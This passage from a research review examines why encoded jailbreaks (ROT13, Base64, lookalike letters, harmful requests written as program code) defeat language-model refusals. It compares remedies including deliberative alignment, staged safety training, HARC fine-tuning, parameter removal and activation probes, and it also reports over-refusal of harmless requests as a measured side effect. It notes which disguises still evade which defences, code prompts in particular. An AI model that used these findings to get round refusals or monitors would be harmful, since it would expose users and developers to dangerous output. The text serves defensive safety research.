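| Decode the request before answering | Refusal returns | Refusal returns if the model acts on harm in plain text |
| Strengthen the link from harm to refusal | Little change | Refusal returns |
| Remove the ability to write harmful answers | Harmful answers fall | Harmful answers fall |
| Read the activations with a probe | The probe misses the request | The probe catches the request |

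Having the model decode the request before answering is a weaker test than it may seem. Encoded jailbreaks are interesting mainly because the model refuses the same request in plain text, so both explanations usually predict that decoding first will restore refusal. The test is more informative when the model writes out the plain text and still answers, because the encoding can no longer be hiding the harm.

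### Decoding the request first

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1, an early model that reasons in writing before it replies. OpenAI taught o1 the text of its safety rules. Previous methods used such rules only to label training examples, so the model never saw them.

OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It added the relevant rules to a set of prompts and had the model reason about the rules before answering. It then deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model learned to recall the rules unaided. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from a second model that had access to the rules.

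OpenAI's main example is a ROT13-encoded request for a way to take payments that police could not trace. o1 decoded the request in its reasoning, identified the encoding as a trick, compared the request with the rules and refused. OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. But a single example can't show how often o1 refused encoded requests, and the two models differ in more than their reasoning.

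Later reasoning models differed in Handa and colleagues' tests. GPT-5 gave no unsafe answers in ROT13, while gpt-oss-20b seemed to give many, although the judge probably overcounted them. Being able to reason in writing evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse a harmful request it has decoded.

The best way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for encoded requests. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) did it for general prompts in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, testing four open models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They sampled 32 answers per prompt in each setting and recorded whether most were refusals.

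Reasoning left this majority verdict unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning refused fewer harmless prompts but gave more harmful answers. GPT-OSS-20B resisted harmful prompts better but refused more harmless ones.

The models also seemed to settle on an outcome early. A probe at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. Ri and colleagues then cut the reasoning short at various points, sampled eight replies from each shortened version and measured how much the replies disagreed:

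disagreement = 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of replies that refuse

This measure is 1 if half of the eight replies refuse and 0 if all eight do the same thing. With only a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. Passages that appeared to reverse an earlier conclusion in the reasoning usually had little effect on the reply.

If encoded requests followed this pattern, decoding during the reasoning would often come too late. But there is good reason to expect them to differ, because a model given a plain-text request has all the relevant information before it starts to reason. If it can read an encoded request only by spelling out the text, it learns what the request means while reasoning. That could change the outcome much more than further thought about a request it already understands.

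A useful experiment would therefore add a third condition, with reasoning off but a correct plain-text copy of the encoded request in the prompt. If the copy restored refusal as well as reasoning did, the model would need only the plain text to refuse. If reasoning worked better, deliberating about the request would matter too. Running the same three conditions on harmless requests would measure how often the model wrongly refuses in each.

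### More safety training

More training of the usual kind might also restore refusal. Tülu-3-8B is a good test because its developers released the model after each of three training stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers. The second, preference training, uses pairs of answers to teach the model which is better. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

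*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* compares the three versions on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The table gives refusals per 100 requests and the harm gap, which is the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

| | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text: harmful | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Plain text: harmless | 45 | 17 | 16 |
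| Plain text: harm gap | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Lookalike letters: harmful | 99 | 90 | 94 |
| Lookalike letters: harmless | 79 | 61 | 48 |
| Lookalike letters: harm gap | 20 | 29 | 46 |
| Shortfall between the gaps | 35 | 50 | 34 |

Over the last two stages, the harm gap grew by 25 points in plain text and 26 points in lookalike letters, so it remained smaller in lookalike letters by almost the same amount as before. This is evidence against a strict version of mismatched generalization, in which safety training has no effect on encoded text.

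Nearly all of the benefit came from answering more harmless requests. Refusals of harmless requests fell by 29 points in plain text and 31 points in lookalike letters, while refusals of harmful requests fell slightly in both. This remedy may have made the model less wary in general without making it better at recognising harm. The developers had added harmless examples to the training data to reduce unnecessary refusals.

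An earlier version of the analysis lacked the plain-text results. The researchers saw refusals of encoded harmless requests fall from stage to stage and concluded that training was gradually repairing the effect of the encoding. They withdrew that claim when the plain-text figures showed a similar fall.

The plain-text and encoded gaps rose by similar amounts from beginning to end, but not at each stage. Preference training raised the plain-text gap by 24 points and the encoded gap by 9, so the shortfall grew to 50 points. During reinforcement learning, the plain-text gap barely moved and the encoded gap rose by 17 points. Some of this unevenness could be chance, because there were only 100 requests of each kind.

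It is also uncertain whether the shortfall stayed constant. The researchers call the result a measured cancellation, and there is good evidence that both gaps grew. But treating the samples as independent gives the change in the shortfall a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so training could have narrowed the shortfall considerably, or widened it.

In the finished Tülu model, being told that the text was encoded caused more of the loss of refusal than the lookalike letters did. Much of the remaining problem may therefore be how the model reacts to being told about an encoding, so even a shortfall in refusal that never changed would not show that Tülu fails to recognise harm in lookalike letters.

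### Linking harm to refusal

Chua and colleagues designed their fine-tuning method, HARC, to strengthen the link between harm and refusal. It uses two scores at selected layers. The harmfulness score, h, is the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the user's instruction. The refusal score, r, is the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at a template token after the instruction. Training reduces these losses:

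loss on a harmful request = max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

loss on a harmless request = max(0, h) + max(0, r)

Suppose a role-play jailbreak has h = 0.5 and r = 0.1. The first term of the loss is zero and the second is 0.4, so training would raise only the refusal score. If a harmful request written as program code had both scores at zero, the loss would be 1, and training would raise both. A harmless request has no loss if neither score is positive.

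HARC applies the same losses to activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model recognises harm only once it has begun to write. Two further loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

The table shows a judge's average harmfulness ratings for answers to four attacks, before and after HARC. The ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1, so 0.35 does not mean that 35% of attacks succeeded.

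| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Llama-3.1-8B: after | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Qwen2.5-7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Program code | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |

HARC nearly eliminated harmful answers to prompts that used persuasion or nested fiction, but had only a modest effect on code prompts. This is roughly what one would expect if the models fail to recognise harm in code. Before training, harmful code prompts produced little signal along either direction, and after training their activations were still close to those of harmless requests. Chua and colleagues conclude that HARC strengthens existing recognition but can't create it.

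Their mathematical explanation for this is doubtful. They argue that the losses provide almost no training signal when an activation is at right angles to the two directions. But a cosine changes fastest at right angles, so by their formula a harmful code prompt should produce a strong signal if it is in the training data. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained few or no requests in this format. In that case, the training did not generalise to code, which is compatible with either explanation of the original failure.

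HARC also doesn't isolate the link between harmfulness and refusal, because its losses raise both scores. A fall in harmful answers could come from better recognition, a stronger push towards refusal, or both. A better test would raise the refusal score only in proportion to a request's existing harmfulness score.

In Llama, successful rewordings had a negative harmfulness signal at the prompt, yet HARC cut the rewording attack's score from 0.470 to 0.060. Ordinary fine-tuning on written refusals cut it slightly further, to 0.047. So a remedy can work well even without a harm signal at the prompt, and it doesn't have to target the link.

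The same ordinary fine-tuning made code attacks more successful, raising their score from 0.350 to 0.455 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.505 in Qwen. It also increased refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, from 11% to 24% in Llama and from 9% to 34% in Qwen. This is a particularly clear case of mismatched generalization, because the training made the models more cautious in ordinary English while making them less safe in code.

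Chua and colleagues also trained versions that applied the losses only at the prompt or only during the answer. On code attacks, where a lower score is better, answer-only training did better in Llama (0.220, compared with 0.270 for prompt-only), but prompt-only training did better in Qwen (0.270, compared with 0.330 for answer-only). Only the Llama result would fit late recognition. In Llama, both versions also did better on code attacks than full HARC, so the differences may partly reflect variation between training runs.

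HARC had a larger effect on code in bigger models. The score fell from 0.688 to 0.242 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.632 to 0.438 in Qwen2.5-72B. Larger models may represent harm in code more clearly, which would make the training more effective, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

HARC reduced refusals on XSTest in the small models, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. It increased them in the large models, from 4.8% to 6.5% in Llama and from 0.4% to 3.5% in Qwen. The increase was larger on CoCoNot, another benchmark with harmless requests, where Qwen2.5-72B's refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

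Adding preference training to HARC lowered the code score in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.060, but refusals of harmless requests on CoCoNot rose to 19.5%, from 7.4% in the original model. Neither benchmark measures refusals of harmless requests that use the code attack's disguise. The model's score on ordinary programming problems fell only from 62.2% to 59.8%, so it had not begun to refuse all code. Another method, RepBend, reduced the code score to 0.025 in Qwen2.5-7B, but the model then refused every harmless request on both benchmarks.

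### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

A more drastic change is to remove the parameters that a model uses to write harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, from April 2026, does this by scoring each parameter on a set of harmful requests with answers:

score = parameter value × gradient of the loss

The loss is low when the model gives the harmful answer a high probability, and the gradient is how fast the loss changes as the parameter increases. If a parameter is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, their product, the score, is −0.1. Setting the parameter to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1, making the harmful answer less likely. The researchers removed the parameters with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

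They then sent the models 150 harmful requests in Base64. The share of Qwen2.5-14B's replies that exceeded a threshold for harmfulness fell from 20.9% (about 31 replies) before the change to 2.0% (three replies) after it. In Qwen2.5-32B, the share fell from 17.8% to 3.1%.

Both explanations of encoded jailbreaks predict this result, because removing the chosen parameters would leave a model unable to write the answer whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and ignored it. In the study's main tests, removing random parameters of similar size had almost no effect on harmful answers, so the choice of parameters does matter. But the chosen parameters are needed to produce an answer, which happens after any judgement of the request.

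The models could still recognise harmful requests afterwards, but the researchers tested this only in plain text. Asking the original Qwen models whether the Base64 requests were harmful would have been a better test of recognition, although they might have answered correctly only because the question prompted them to look for harm.

The researchers found the parameters using plain-text requests, but removing those parameters also reduced harmful answers to Base64 requests. The models therefore seem to use some of the same parameters to write harmful answers whether the request is in plain text or Base64. This fits the idea that a model's ability to answer extends to encoded text more readily than its refusal does.

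The change also made the models refuse harmless questions about financial advice more often, and their general performance fell most on instruction following. The Base64 test included no harmless requests, so we don't know how often the models would wrongly refuse encoded ones. Some of the improvement could come from the models refusing Base64 more often regardless of its content. More refusal can't explain the method's whole effect, because in other tests harmful answers fell sharply even when the researchers had disabled refusal.

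### Reading the activations from outside

A developer can also leave the model's refusal as it is and attach a probe that blocks a request when it detects harm. If encoded jailbreaks work because the model recognises harm but doesn't use that recognition to refuse, the probe should be effective, since it can use the same signal. The probe from He and colleagues continued to work on ciphers that a model had learned to read, which is encouraging.

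Anthropic developed such a system for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with weaknesses in the company's previous defence, which used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless text, or have the model answer in terms that made sense only alongside the prompt.

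The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with one that also reads the answer, in the context of the conversation, as the model writes it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, or about 19 and 9 per million. Some requests split into scattered pieces became detectable only when the model started to put them together in its answer. This resembles late recognition, except that a separate classifier, not the model, detects the harm.

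The final version adds probes. A probe on the guarded model's activations screens every exchange, and a combination of a probe and a separate classifier examines the suspicious ones. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no single jailbreak got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss encoded text only briefly. They note that a classifier can understand an answer in Base64 without seeing the prompt, and that Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block ciphers. Their overall results don't show how much the probes, as opposed to the other classifiers, contributed on encoded requests. Because the system also reads answers, its success doesn't show that the guarded model had represented the harm by the end of the request.

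The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier defence. This overall rate is low, but the rate may be high for people who send harmless encoded text. If one exchange in 10,000 contained such text and the system flagged every one of them, they would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. Measuring the rate for harmless encoded requests would require a separate sample of them.

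Google has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, applying them only to the prompt. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because many average their scores over all the tokens. If 10 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.05. A probe that uses the highest score would still give 5.

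New probe designs helped with long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues did not fully solve the problem for jailbreaks or long conversations. Encoded text also differs from ordinary training data, so a probe might miss a harmful request that the model does represent as harmful, because the boundary the probe learned may not fit encoded text. A missed request is therefore weaker evidence of recognition failure than the opening table suggests.

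False alarms are a particular concern for these probes because defenders ask many of the same cybersecurity questions as attackers. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on harmless traffic the most weight when they set the thresholds. They also passed uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors overall than either the probe or the language model alone. The second check would help with an encoded request only if the language model could decode it.
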